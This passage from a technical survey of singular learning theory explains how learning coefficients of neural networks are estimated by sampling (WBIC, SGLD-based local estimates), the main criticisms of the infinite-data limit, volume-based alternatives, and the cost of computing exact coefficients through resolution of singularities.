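because the boundary term, w·exp(−a·w^(2k)), vanishes at both ends. Dividing both sides by the integral on the left leaves 1 = 2k times the mean of a·w^(2k). The mean of nβK is therefore exactly 1/(2k) for every n and β. For K = x² + y⁴, the draws of x and y are independent, so the two means add up to 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which is the value that took two blow-ups to find.

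The gamma distribution also has variance λ, so the average of N independent draws has a relative error of about 1/√(λN), which is 1 percent for λ = 100 and N = 100. A large coefficient therefore needs fewer independent draws than a small one for the same relative accuracy, although draws from practical samplers are not independent.

Convergence is slower when the multiplicity is above 1. For K = x²y² on the square used earlier, λ is 1/2, but the mean of nβK is about 1/2 − 1/(log nβ + 1.96). This mean is 0.41 when nβ is 10,000 and only 0.45 when nβ is 100 million. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) likewise gives the estimator's bias as proportional to 1/log(nβ).

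### Why β is set to 1/log n

K depends on the true distribution, so a statistician has to replace it with something computed from the data. The natural substitute is the excess loss on the sample, L_n(w) − L_n(w₀), where w₀ is a true parameter. Its average over possible samples is K(w), but any one sample adds noise. After multiplication by n, the signal is nK(w) and the noise is of order √(nK(w)).

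Typical draws have nK near λ/β, so the noise is about √(β/λ) times the signal. At β = 1, the ordinary Bayesian posterior, this ratio does not shrink as the dataset grows. Taking more draws does not reduce it either, because all of them use the same data. Lowering β reduces the ratio by letting the draws spread to parameters with higher loss. But nβ must still go to infinity for the draws to concentrate near the zeros of K, where the volume law holds.

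A β proportional to 1/log n meets both requirements. For such a β, Watanabe proves that

mean of nL_n(w) = nL_n(w₀) + λ/β + U_n·√(λ/(2β)) + O_p(1),

where U_n is a random variable with mean zero, and with variance below 1 if the model can represent the truth. Subtracting nL_n(w₀) and multiplying by β gives λ plus an error that goes to zero. For a million data points, 1/log n is 0.072. If λ is 10, the U_n term then contributes a standard deviation of at most 0.60.

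Watanabe set β to exactly 1/log n because he wanted to estimate the free energy F_n for model selection. The leading terms of F_n are nL_n(w₀) + λ log n, and those of the sampled mean of nL_n(w) are nL_n(w₀) + λ/β, so they agree when β = 1/log n. The mean at this temperature is the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC.

An exact relation also underlies this match. When the likelihood is raised to the power β, the derivative of the free energy with respect to β is the mean of nL_n(w) at that temperature. F_n is therefore the integral of this mean from β = 0 to β = 1. An older method computes the integral numerically by sampling at a series of temperatures, which takes a huge amount of computation. But the mean falls steadily as β rises, so it equals F_n at exactly one β. Watanabe shows that this β times log n tends to 1, so WBIC needs samples at only one temperature.

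To illustrate the method, Watanabe generated 100 data sets of 500 points each from a reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. WBIC was lowest for the correct rank in all 100. Watanabe also estimated λ by comparing the means at two temperatures, which cancels the unknown nL_n(w₀). The average estimates were within 3 percent of the known values.

Watanabe's proof uses Hironaka's theorem only to establish that a resolution exists. It requires K to be analytic and, when the truth lies outside the model, the same variance condition as the free energy expansion.

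### Keeping the samples near one solution

WBIC averages over the whole parameter space, which no sampler can explore for a deep network. Lau and colleagues were in any case interested in the particular weights w* at which training stops. Ideally one would confine the draws to a small ball around w*, but it is hard to sample inside a hard boundary. Lau and colleagues instead add a quadratic term to the exponent, so that the density is proportional to

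exp( −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² ).

The localization strength γ acts like a spring that pulls each draw back towards w*. The estimate of the local learning coefficient is then

λ̂(w*) = nβ · ( mean of L_n(w) over the draws − L_n(w*) ), with β = 1/log n.

It is low if the loss barely rises when the weights move around w*, and high if most movements raise the loss.

Graziani's two-weight network shows that if γ is too small, sampling can estimate the coefficient of the wrong parameter. Take the case where the network squares its input, the true function is zero, and K = b²a⁴, and start at a = 1, b = 0. The local coefficient is 1/2 there and 1/4 at the origin. Let nβ be 10,000 and use K itself in place of the empirical loss. With γ = 100, the draws stay within a few tenths of the starting point, and the estimate is 0.50. With γ = 1, the pull toward the starting point is weaker. Most draws end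 up near the origin, where there is far more volume with low K, and the estimate is about 0.25, which matches the coefficient at the origin.

Too strong a spring also distorts the answer. For a single weight with K = ½hw², the estimate is

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ),

which is close to the correct 1/2 only if γ is much smaller than nβh. When γ is much larger, the spring holds the weight so tightly that the loss hardly changes, and the estimate falls towards zero. For runs that go wrong, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10. They used γ = 1 for ResNet18.

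The local version has a less complete theory than WBIC. Lau and colleagues state that Watanabe's proofs extend to the free energy with the spring included, but they only conjecture that its coefficient equals the LLC, under conditions on γ that nobody has worked out. The local free energy formula also assumes that no equally good parameter near w* has a lower coefficient than w*.

A local estimate applies only to the solution that training found. It cannot replace the global λ in comparisons of whole models, because another equally good solution may have a lower coefficient, as the origin does in Graziani's network.

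### The sampling loop

Watanabe drew samples with the Metropolis method, which proposes a random move and accepts or rejects it by comparing the losses before and after. Each comparison requires the loss over the entire data set, which takes too much computation for a large network. Lau and colleagues use SGLD, which estimates the gradient from a small batch at each step and accepts every move, so a step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

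The inputs are the trained weights w*, the n data points, a batch size, a step size ε, the localization strength γ and the number of steps. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Set β = 1/log n and start at w = w*.
2. Draw a random batch of data. Compute the average loss L_B(w) on this batch and its gradient, and record the loss.
3. Replace w with w + (ε/2)·[γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L_B(w)] + η, where η is a vector of independent normal random numbers with variance ε.
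4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of steps.
5. Discard the burn-in, meaning the losses recorded before the sampler settled down.
6. Average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

In step 3, the gradient pushes the weights towards lower loss, γ pulls them back towards w*, and the noise η spreads them out. The run starts at a minimum, so the recorded loss climbs at first and levels off when these forces balance. Including the low early losses would make the estimate too low. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward drift in the loss can mean a serious underestimate. In their experiments on deep linear networks and ResNet18, they discarded the first 90 percent of each run.

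Their pseudocode describes a single run, or chain. Starting several chains at w* with different random numbers and averaging the results reduces the random error. Wide disagreement between chains is a sign that the sampler has not settled.

According to Lau and colleagues, the step size is the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler does not settle in the available time and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the run diverge. To choose a value, they calculate how often the Metropolis rule would have accepted the moves, and aim for 90 to 95 percent. Larger networks need smaller steps and longer runs. They used 10,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷ for deep linear networks with about a thousand weights, and 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ for those with about 100 million.

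Later researchers often use variants of SGLD that adapt the step size to each weight, which gave better estimates on deep linear networks in *From Global to Local* (2025). A negative estimate is another warning sign. It means the sampler found lower losses than at w*, for instance because training had not reached a minimum. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that even when a run shows no warning signs, no theorem guarantees that SGLD has converged.

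### What a run needs and what it costs

The sampling loop requires only the weights, the data and a program that computes gradients, which anyone who has trained a network already has. It uses the data in place of a formula for the true distribution. Nobody has to choose centres for blow-ups, keep track of charts or find a polynomial comparable to K. The computation per step grows with the size of the network in the same way as in training.

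Sampling still takes a lot of computation in total. In the ResNet18 experiments with different learning rates, each training run processed about 15.4 million images, counting repeats, in 30,000 steps. One LLC estimate took 3,000 steps with larger batches, or 6.1 million images, which is 40 percent of the training run. Lau and colleagues made an estimate every 1,000 training steps, so estimating the coefficient throughout a run meant processing about twelve times as many images as the training itself. Even so, the estimates can be computed, whereas no exact method exists for this network.

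### Uses of the estimates

Recent studies have applied the estimator to very different kinds of network. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* covers grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after fitting its training data. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks trained to satisfy physical equations. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) replaces the loss with regret, which measures how far an agent's reward falls short of the best achievable.

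*Patterning* uses LLC estimates to choose training data. In it, George Wang and Daniel Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses are correctly nested. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is wrongly nested. A network could therefore get all the training examples right by checking the nesting or by counting. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a network that checks the nesting rejects them.

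Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the LLC of each kind of solution. They added strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. This raised the estimated LLC of networks that check nesting but hardly changed it for networks that count. Bayesian theory predicts that training on the new data will favor counting. All 100 networks retrained on it learned to count, and their average accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004.

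The reverse experiment worked less well. Wang and Murfet added other strings to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the estimates fell for both solutions, more so for nesting. The gap still moved in favor of nesting, and average accuracy rose to 0.497. In both experiments, the difference between the estimates predicted the direction of the change. This is evidence that the estimates are useful for comparisons, but it does not prove that the LLC caused the change, since the added strings could have influenced training in other ways.

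The largest networks in the sampling studies discussed here are the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared LLC estimates for these models with how far they could compress them by quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. If λ is low, a large volume of nearby weights has almost the same loss, so coarse rounding should do little harm. For each training checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. This number rose linearly with the estimated LLC over a large range of checkpoints, with an R² of 0.98 for the models in their main comparison.

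Urdshals and colleagues treat this result as an independent check on the estimates, since nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. It checks only relative values, because the fit would be just as good if every estimate for a model were too low by the same factor. The LLC estimates also rose throughout training, so other quantities that grow during training might correlate with compressibility too. Urdshals and colleagues name sensitivity to sampler settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values as the main limitations of their approach.

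## The case that the exact limit matters little for a trained network

The learning coefficient λ describes infinitely small loss differences, which only an infinite amount of data could resolve. A real network is trained on finite data and rarely reaches an exact minimum of the population loss. Some researchers therefore doubt that the limiting value is very informative about a trained network, even when it can be calculated.

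### A coefficient that depends on scale

Take a single parameter x and

K = δ²x² + x⁴,

where δ is a small fixed number. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the K of a model that predicts two quantities as δx and x² when the true value of both is zero.

If δ is not zero, however small it is, the first term dominates once x is small enough, so K behaves like x² and λ is 1/2. If δ is exactly zero, only x⁴ is left and λ is 1/4.

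The two terms are equal at x = δ, where K = 2δ⁴. At loss differences well above δ⁴, K behaves like x⁴ whether or not δ is zero. One can follow the change by measuring the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at a finite ε, instead of taking the limit. If the parameters with K < ε are those between −x and x, this slope is

½ · (δ² + x²) / (δ² + 2x²).

It is close to 1/4 when x is much larger than δ, equals 1/3 at x = δ, and tends to 1/2 as x goes to zero.

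The sampling estimate, the mean of nβK, changes in the same way. For δ = 0.01, δ⁴ is 10⁻⁸, so the change comes near nβ = 10⁸:

| nβ | Mean of nβK |
|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.252 |
| 10⁶ | 0.266 |
| 10⁸ | 0.367 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.493 |
| 10¹² | 0.500 |

With β = 1/log n, nβ reaches 10⁸ only with more than two billion data points. A million points are too few to determine whether δ is 0 or 0.01. In the ordinary posterior for a million points, raising δ from 0 to 0.01 lowers the log-likelihood of a typical draw by about 0.03, too little to detect above the sampling noise. Yet the same change doubles the exact coefficient, as would raising δ from 0 to 10⁻¹⁰.

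A network has many such directions, each with its own δ. With 1,000 of them, the estimate would rise from 250 to 500 as nβ grows. If the values of δ are spread over several orders of magnitude, the rise is gradual, and the estimate may not level off at any nβ that real datasets allow.

### How small errors change the exact answer

Deep linear networks show the same sensitivity. For a network that multiplies two 100 by 100 matrices, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 3,987.5 when the true product has rank 10. Adding random noise to every entry of the true product, however weak the noise is, raises the rank to 100 and λ to 5,000.

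In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT stands for singular learning theory), Dmitry Vaintrob bases a general objection on this sensitivity. Theorists usually find the singularities of an idealized loss, which differs slightly from the real loss, for example because a network may only approximate a polynomial with sigmoid functions. Almost any such difference removes the extra degeneracy, so the limiting coefficient of the real loss can differ from that of the idealized one. Vaintrob adds that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to guarantee the singular prediction is exponential in some power of the number of parameters, but concedes that worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic.

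An idealized loss is useful in practice only if it describes the network over a useful range of sample sizes. For matrix products, Vaintrob says that this requires a gap in the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. Some must be practically zero, and the sample size n must be much larger than the inverse square of the smallest of the others. In trained networks, most singular values of a weight matrix roughly follow a power law with no such gap, where the i-th is proportional to i^(−α) and α is between about 0.3 and 0.5. Vaintrob concludes that the singular prediction fails at every sample size for such matrices, but leaves out the derivation, so this stronger claim still needs a published proof.

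Vaintrob's other example is a network that learns modular addition. In a statistical analysis of the neurons, each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from a fixed distribution. The leading term of the free energy is then an integral over that distribution, and this integral need not be rational, although λ must be. This doesn't contradict Watanabe's theorem, because the analysis applies only while n is below some exponential in the number of neurons.

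### Estimates that respond to an effective distribution

If the data can't resolve fine detail, an estimate may reflect a simplified version of the data. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) develops this idea for language models, which read text as word fragments called tokens. It starts with a table of the probabilities that one sequence of tokens follows another, then uses a singular value decomposition to split the table into a sum of patterns called modes.

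In the simplest case, x is always followed by y, and y never follows anything else. This pair forms a mode whose singular value is the square root of the frequency of x, so rare pairs give small modes. In real text, one of the larger modes links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to a following "to". Chen and Murfet define the effective true distribution by dropping all the modes below a cutoff and taking the closest probability distribution that the remaining modes can form.

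Their main theorem compares two SGLD runs with the same random noise, one using data from the true distribution and the other using data from the effective one. Suppose that, wherever the runs go, the dropped modes change the gradient of the population loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. With enough data, the two LLC estimates probably differ by no more than a multiple of A plus 2nβB. If A and B are small enough, the estimate cannot be used to distinguish the two distributions.

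This may explain why LLC estimates often look stable even though the LLC is defined at a local minimum and the weights of a trained language model are probably not at one. Chen and Murfet suggest that the weights may be closer to a minimum of the loss for the patterns the model has already learned, but they do not claim to have settled the matter.

The theorem also suggests that the inverse temperature β sets the resolution of the estimate. Raising β magnifies the effect of the dropped modes, so the cutoff must be lowered to keep the two estimates equally close. Raising nβ likewise reveals the x² term in the δ example. Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 for recent estimates on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. At that setting, an estimate of 10 means that the sampled weights have an average loss one unit above that of the trained weights, which is far from an infinitely small difference.

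The paper contains no LLC experiment, and its theorem's conditions are demanding. The product of nβ and the largest curvature of the loss must be smaller than the localization strength γ. With the Pythia settings, where γ is 300, the curvature must stay below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements for large transformers, but they cite a value of 150 for a small image classifier. Localization this strong also pushes the estimate for a single quadratic direction below 1/4, by the formula given earlier, when the correct value is 1/2. The theorem therefore covers only runs in which localization already distorts the estimate considerably. It also requires large batches, whereas SGLD normally uses small ones.

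### Measuring the volume itself

Another response to the limits of λ is to measure the volume V(ε) at a chosen tolerance and ignore the exponent. This volume includes the effect of the constant in front of ε^λ, which can matter a great deal when there are many parameters. Suppose one solution has a coefficient 100 lower than another's, but its low-loss region is ten times narrower in each of 1,000 directions. The lower coefficient gives it a free-energy advantage of 100·log n, and the narrower region gives it a disadvantage of 1,000·log 10. At equal loss, it becomes the more probable solution only when n exceeds 10 billion.

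Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, want to compare volumes across unrelated solutions and over the full range of tolerances. They define a neighbourhood as the weights that can be reached in a straight line from the trained weights while the outputs stay within a small Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trained network's outputs. This divergence is zero at the trained weights by definition, so the method does not require training to have reached a minimum of the loss. They measure the neighbourhood's volume under the distribution used to initialize the network, so the volume is the probability that randomly initialized weights fall in the neighbourhood.

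To estimate this volume, they pick random directions and search along each one for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. They then average r raised to the power of the number of parameters, and weight the result by the initialization distribution. The average is correct in expectation, but in practice it usually comes out millions of orders of magnitude too small, because a few rare directions contain most of the volume. They therefore sample flatter directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimizer collects during training to identify them, and correct for the uneven sampling.

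For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters and a cutoff of 0.01 nats (units of natural logarithm), the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000. That equals about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits of an ordinary floating-point number. The estimate may be this small partly because some weights have moved far from their initial values, where the initialization distribution has little mass. But the method also tends to underestimate volume, and Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the truth.

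Comparisons between volumes are more convincing than the absolute values. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters twice, once normally and once with an extra loss term that encouraged errors on a held-out set. The second network fitted its training data but generalized worse. It ended up with the smaller volume, though it had the larger one for much of training. The volumes crossed at around 30,000 steps, when the networks' performance on new data also diverged.

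When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff on the Pythia model, the volume followed a power law with an exponent of about half the number of parameters, as in a regular model. They suggest that the divergence may be less singular than the training loss, or that the initialization distribution cuts off the flat directions.

Sampling along random straight lines could also produce this exponent. For K = x² + y⁴ at ε = 10⁻⁸, about 94 percent of the low-loss area lies in the 6 percent of directions closest to the vertical. In the other directions the quadratic term determines r, so a sample that misses the near-vertical directions gives an exponent of 1 instead of 3/4. With millions of parameters, a thousand random directions could easily miss all the directions that contain most of the low-loss volume. The measured exponent is therefore weak evidence that the network is regular at these scales.

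### The forum dispute over infinite data

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) objects to using the theory to explain why neural networks generalize. Classical learning theory shows that well-behaved learners generalize when data are unlimited. The puzzle is why networks generalize when they have more parameters than data points, and Skalse argues that a theory of the infinite-data limit cannot explain this.

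Skalse also doubts that the most singular points dominate the posterior in practice. For K = x²y² on the square used earlier, the most singular point is the origin, and a central square with sides a tenth as long contains 18 percent of the area where K is below a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. That share grows to 55 percent at 10⁻⁸ and 76 percent at 10⁻¹⁶. The origin dominates only at tolerances that would take enormous amounts of data to resolve.

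A further objection is that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. Skalse illustrates this with a degree-four polynomial that has 15 parameters. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two others, that of x² a product of three, and so on. Skalse claims that the learning coefficient favours complicated solutions in this example. One of the first replies questioned this, and the exact rules for computing λ confirm the doubt. K is comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the five polynomial coefficients. Each error depends on its own parameters and contributes 1/2 to λ, whether or not the true coefficient is zero, so λ is 5/2 for both the constant function 1 and x⁴. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant function.

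Skalse's general point holds even though this example fails. In Lau and colleagues' mixture of the identity function and a random lookup table, the lookup table has the lower coefficient. Skalse attributes generalization to simple functions occupying exponentially more of parameter space than complex ones. This explanation is about volume, which Scherlis and Belrose try to measure.

Murfet replied by separating two questions. The first is how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all, given that criteria like BIC penalize each parameter. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, provided that the infinite-data limit and the Bayesian treatment of training are appropriate. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data. Murfet agreed that the theory does not explain this, and Skalse accepted that as a fair statement of the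 criticism. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré saw no reason why researchers couldn't study how Skalse's explanation relates to the learning coefficient.

Another reply in the thread says that only experiments can show whether the limit is useful at realistic sample sizes. It reports that the free energy formula has worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in toy models, but that its usefulness for large language models is an open question. A further reply warns against reading λ as the size of a region and prefers the interpretation in bits that Lau and colleagues also use. The interpretation in bits is the right reading of the theorem, but it does not show that trained networks are precise enough for the theorem to apply.

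### What exact values can still settle

Exact coefficients can rank classes of solutions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives a formula for networks with one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. For addition modulo p, each distinct active neuron adds (3p − 1)/2 to the coefficient, or 34 when p is 23, up to a ceiling set by the number of quadratic functions the outputs can form. Solutions that need fewer distinct neurons therefore have lower coefficients. The formula assumes that the neurons satisfy no special algebraic relations, and the paper does not classify every solution. The objection about small errors also applies, because a neuron whose contribution is necessary but tiny still counts in full.

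Exact calculation also shows which degeneracies persist as data grow. The two-matrix network has 20,000 weights, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 10,000. Inserting any invertible 100 by 100 matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the product unchanged. This freedom lowers λ to 5,000 for every true product of full rank, and it remains however much data there is. The further drop to 3,987.5 requires the true rank to be exactly 10, and enough data would reveal any departure from that rank. Vaintrob expects the permanent degeneracy to be small in real networks compared with the effects that people measure. That is plausible for ReLU networks, where the rescaling symmetry lowers λ by only 1/2 per neuron, or 50 for a layer of 100 neurons.

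The δ example also shows why testing samplers requires exact knowledge of K. At nβ = 10⁶, the correct mean of the estimate is 0.266, which is 47 percent below the exact λ of 1/2. Someone who didn't know K couldn't tell whether that gap came from the temperature or from a faulty sampler.

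## Whether the number of coordinate charts can be kept manageable

An exact calculation of λ has to bring every chart of a resolution into normal crossing form. In a large parameter space, a single blow-up creates many charts, and some of them need further blow-ups, which create more. Exact calculation is feasible for realistic networks only if mathematicians can keep the number of charts small or find a reason to ignore most of them.

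### How charts multiply

Blowing up a centre of codimension c, meaning a set where c coordinates are zero, replaces one chart with c charts. Each new chart covers the directions into the centre in which a particular one of those coordinates is not zero. A point in the plane has codimension 2, so each round of the x² + y⁴ example produced two charts. If c is 10 and every chart needs another blow-up of the same kind, five rounds can leave 10⁵ = 100,000 charts. This is the worst case, since many charts usually need fewer rounds.

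The number of rounds depends on how unevenly K rises in different directions. Take K = x² + y^(2m), where m is any positive whole number. Blow up the origin and put x = st and y = t:

K = t²(s² + t^(2m−2)).

The bracket has the same form as K, with m lowered by one. The other chart is already finished. Ordinary blow-ups therefore take m rounds. After j rounds, the latest chart of this kind has

K = t^(2j) · (s² + t^(2m−2j)), with Jacobian t^j,

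so the ratio for t is (j+1)/(2j). The ratios are 1, 3/4, 2/3 and so on, and the smallest, (m+1)/(2m), appears only in the last round. It is the correct λ, because x² contributes 1/2 and y^(2m) contributes 1/(2m).

A weighted blow-up, which scales the coordinates at different rates, does this in one round instead of the ten otherwise needed for m = 10. Substituting x = s·t^m and y = t gives K = t^(2m)(s² + 1) with Jacobian t^m, so the ratio is (m+1)/(2m). The other substitution, x = ±u^m and y = uv, gives K = u^(2m)(1 + v^(2m)) with a Jacobian proportional to u^m, so the ratio is the same.

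The substitution x = u^m sends m complex values of u to the same x. *Algorithmic resolution via weighted blowings up* (2020) explains that each chart therefore comes with a finite group that identifies some of its points. This does not change λ, because counting a region a fixed number of times changes only the constant in the volume law.

Weighted blow-ups also make it easier to choose centres. Suppose the singular points form two crossing lines. An algorithm that avoids arbitrary choices cannot choose one line over the other, so a classical algorithm blows up the crossing point first. It then needs the history of earlier blow-ups to choose the next centre. *Streamlining resolution of singularities with weighted blow-ups* (2025) describes a method that always picks the worst singular points using only the current geometry, and reports that this method typically needs far fewer blow-ups.

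*Algorithmic resolution via weighted blowings up* presents an implementation of resolution by weighted blow-ups in Singular, a computer algebra system, and finds it "remarkably efficient" in tests against an older algorithm by Orlando Villamayor. The weighted method needs fewer rounds of blow-ups, but each blow-up in c coordinates still produces c charts. Like the older algorithms, it also requires a hypersurface of maximal contact to find the centre. This is a smooth surface, of one dimension less than the surrounding space, that contains the worst singular points nearby.

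### Why one chart is enough for an upper bound

Each chart covers part of the parameter space near the true parameters. The volume V(ε) is at least the volume of that part, and a larger volume means a smaller exponent, so the ratio from any one finished chart is an upper bound on λ. Proving that the ratio equals λ requires showing that no other chart has a smaller one. In the example above, stopping after j rounds gives a valid upper bound of (j+1)/(2j), but we can't tell from the finished charts how far λ is below it.

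Some upper bounds need no blow-ups. Watanabe showed that if fixing d₁ of the parameters makes K zero for all nearby values of the others, then λ is at most d₁/2. In the model with two coins, K is zero when both coins are fair, which fixes two parameters, so λ is at most 1. The exact value is 3/4. Kurumadani derived sharper values at many points where the set of true parameters is smooth. The set is smooth at most true parameters, but the smallest local coefficient may occur where it is not.

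Lin extended the Newton polygon to ideals in any number of variables. The resulting polyhedron always gives an upper bound on the learning coefficient, and the bound is exact if the ideal satisfies a nondegeneracy condition. Lin's library for Singular computes the polyhedron and checks the condition. Lin used these methods to find learning coefficients for a mixture model from a study of 132 schizophrenic patients.

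*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives the broadest bound of this type for neural networks. The network has N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs, with no biases, and its activation function is analytic and zero at zero. The true function needs only H₀ hidden units, so H − H₀ are spare. The bound applies at the parameter where all the weights of the spare units are zero, provided the inputs vary enough to distinguish the terms involved.

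Kurumadani explains the formula as a shopping problem. The items for sale are terms of the activation function's Taylor series, and each costs its degree. For each degree that occurs in the series, the shop stocks M times the number of monomials of that degree in the N inputs. The customer has a budget of N(H − H₀), the number of spare incoming weights, and can buy at most M(H − H₀) items, the number of spare outgoing weights. The customer buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of an item. The bound on 2λ is the number of items bought plus (M + N)H₀, the number of weights in the units that the true function needs.

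For a tanh network with 100 hidden units, one input, one output and a true function that is zero everywhere, λ is at most 5. The series for tanh has only odd-degree terms, so the bound counts one term at each of the degrees 1, 3, 5 and so on, as long as the sum of the degrees doesn't exceed the number of hidden units. The first ten odd numbers add up to 100, so the bound counts ten terms, each contributing 1/2 to λ. A regular model with the same 200 weights would have λ = 100.

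For the activation function e^x − 1, every degree occurs. The first thirteen degrees add up to 91, and the remaining 9 is 9/14 of the next degree, so the bound rises to about 6.8. The formula also applies to swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU, for which the degrees are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. With swish, the bound for this network is about 5.2.

With one input, the bound equals the exact local coefficient that Aoyagi found in 2009 for activation functions whose degrees are evenly spaced, such as tanh and e^x − 1. A bound from one part of the resolution can therefore be exact, although showing this required a separate proof.

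The lowest local coefficient may also lie at a different parameter. If the true function needs at least one hidden unit, the spare units can copy that unit's incoming weights and have outgoing weights of zero. For tanh with one input and one output, Kurumadani finds that this parameter gives a bound no larger than the one from setting all the spare weights to zero, for up to nine spare units. With ten or more, the all-zero setting gives the smaller bound. The smaller bound matches the known learning coefficient. Lin describes finding the points with the smallest local threshold as a difficult problem in itself.

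### What the network bound leaves out

Kurumadani's proof starts with blow-ups that leave one chart without a normal crossing. In that chart, the leading Taylor terms are linear in the spare outgoing weights, with a coefficient matrix that depends on the spare incoming weights. If this matrix has the required rank at some setting of the incoming weights, the inverse function theorem allows the Taylor terms to serve as new coordinates nearby. Further blow-ups then produce a normal crossing.

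Where the matrix loses rank, this change of coordinates cannot be used, so the proof leaves a neighbourhood of the point unresolved. That neighbourhood could contain a ratio smaller than the bound. If the rank condition holds for every nonzero setting of the spare incoming weights, no neighbourhood is left unresolved and the bound is exact.

For tanh with one input and one output, the entries of the matrix are odd powers of the incoming weights. The matrix loses rank if one of these weights is zero or if two are equal or opposite. With 100 spare units, 4,950 pairs could coincide, so points where the matrix loses rank are unavoidable. Aoyagi's exact result shows that these points do not lower λ at this parameter.

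With more inputs, Kurumadani's bound can exceed the exact learning coefficient. For a two-layer linear network with H by H weight matrices and a true function of zero, the bound is H²/2. Aoyagi and Watanabe's exact value is 3H²/8 if H is even and (3H² + 1)/8 if H is odd. For H = 100, the bound is 5,000 and the exact value is 3,750. The bound equals the exact value in the other three of the four cases that Aoyagi and Watanabe distinguish for this model.

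A dimension count like the earlier one for 2 by 2 matrices shows where the difference comes from. Requiring B to have rank k imposes (H − k)² conditions, and requiring A to send all the outputs of B to zero imposes another Hk. The total is

H² − Hk + k²,

and half of this is an upper bound on λ for each k. The rank condition in the proof holds only if B is invertible, which means k = H and gives H²/2. But the total is smallest when k is H/2, which gives 3H²/8. The smallest exponent therefore comes from exactly the matrices that the proof leaves out.

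### What a general algorithm would cost

A general resolution algorithm removes the need to guess which charts matter. Modern versions of Hironaka's procedure choose each centre by restricting the problem to a hypersurface of maximal contact, resolving an auxiliary problem there and using the same centres in the original space. The auxiliary problem has one fewer dimension but can have much higher degree.

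Blanco and Frühbis-Krüger (2011), in *Desingularization Algorithms*, illustrate this with a function that consists of z^k plus lower powers of z whose coefficients depend on the other variables. The auxiliary problem raises those coefficients to powers as high as k!, the product of the whole numbers up to k. For a five-layer linear network whose true function is zero, the lowest-degree terms of K at zero weights have degree 10, and 10! is 3,628,800. Working instead with the ideal generated by the entries of the matrix product lowers the degree to 5 and the factorial to 120, which is another reason to simplify K before trying to resolve it.

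*Effective Hironaka resolution and its Complexity* (Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2012) proves that, for a problem in d dimensions, a function in the Grzegorczyk class E^(d+3) bounds the number of operations, blow-ups and charts this algorithm needs. Grzegorczyk classes rank functions by how many recursions one must nest to define them. E² contains the polynomials, E³ contains towers of exponentials of any fixed height, and E⁴ contains functions in which the height of the tower is a variable. Each extra dimension adds a level of recursion because the algorithm has to solve lower-dimensional problems repeatedly, and the number of repetitions depends on earlier results.

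The theorem gives an upper bound on the complexity of one algorithm. It does not prove that resolution is this hard, let alone computing λ. For two parameters the bound is already in E⁵, whereas the exact two-variable algorithm takes a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the degrees. Bierstone and colleagues also cite polynomial-time algorithms for resolving curves. They compare their theorem with Hilbert's basis theorem for polynomial ideals, whose complexity class, E^(n+1) for n variables, is known to be sharp, but they give no matching lower bound for resolution.

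*Effective resolution of singularities* (Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer version of these estimates, in which the effect of dimension "dwarfs" that of degree. In n dimensions, one blow-up multiplies the number of charts by at most n, which agrees with the count above. But the estimate for the degrees of the polynomials has an exponent of 2^(n+2). For x² + y⁴, it allows a degree of about 280 trillion after one blow-up, while the actual result, t²(s² + t²), has degree 4. Estimates this loose are of little use for predicting what happens in a particular example.

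Blanco and Frühbis-Krüger therefore measured running times. They remark that to a computer scientist the complexity class means "it is completely hopeless to calculate anything with this algorithm". But they also point out that algebraists routinely compute Gröbner bases, a standard tool for solving polynomial equations, even though the worst case for those is very bad too. They compared Singular's general algorithm with one for binomials, equations with only two terms, on a laptop of the time:

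| Equations set to zero | General algorithm | Binomial algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂³x₃³ + x₂²x₃⁵ | 14 charts, 1 s | not applicable |
| x₁² − x₂²x₃² and x₄² + x₂³ | 10 charts, 2 s | 43 charts, 1 s |
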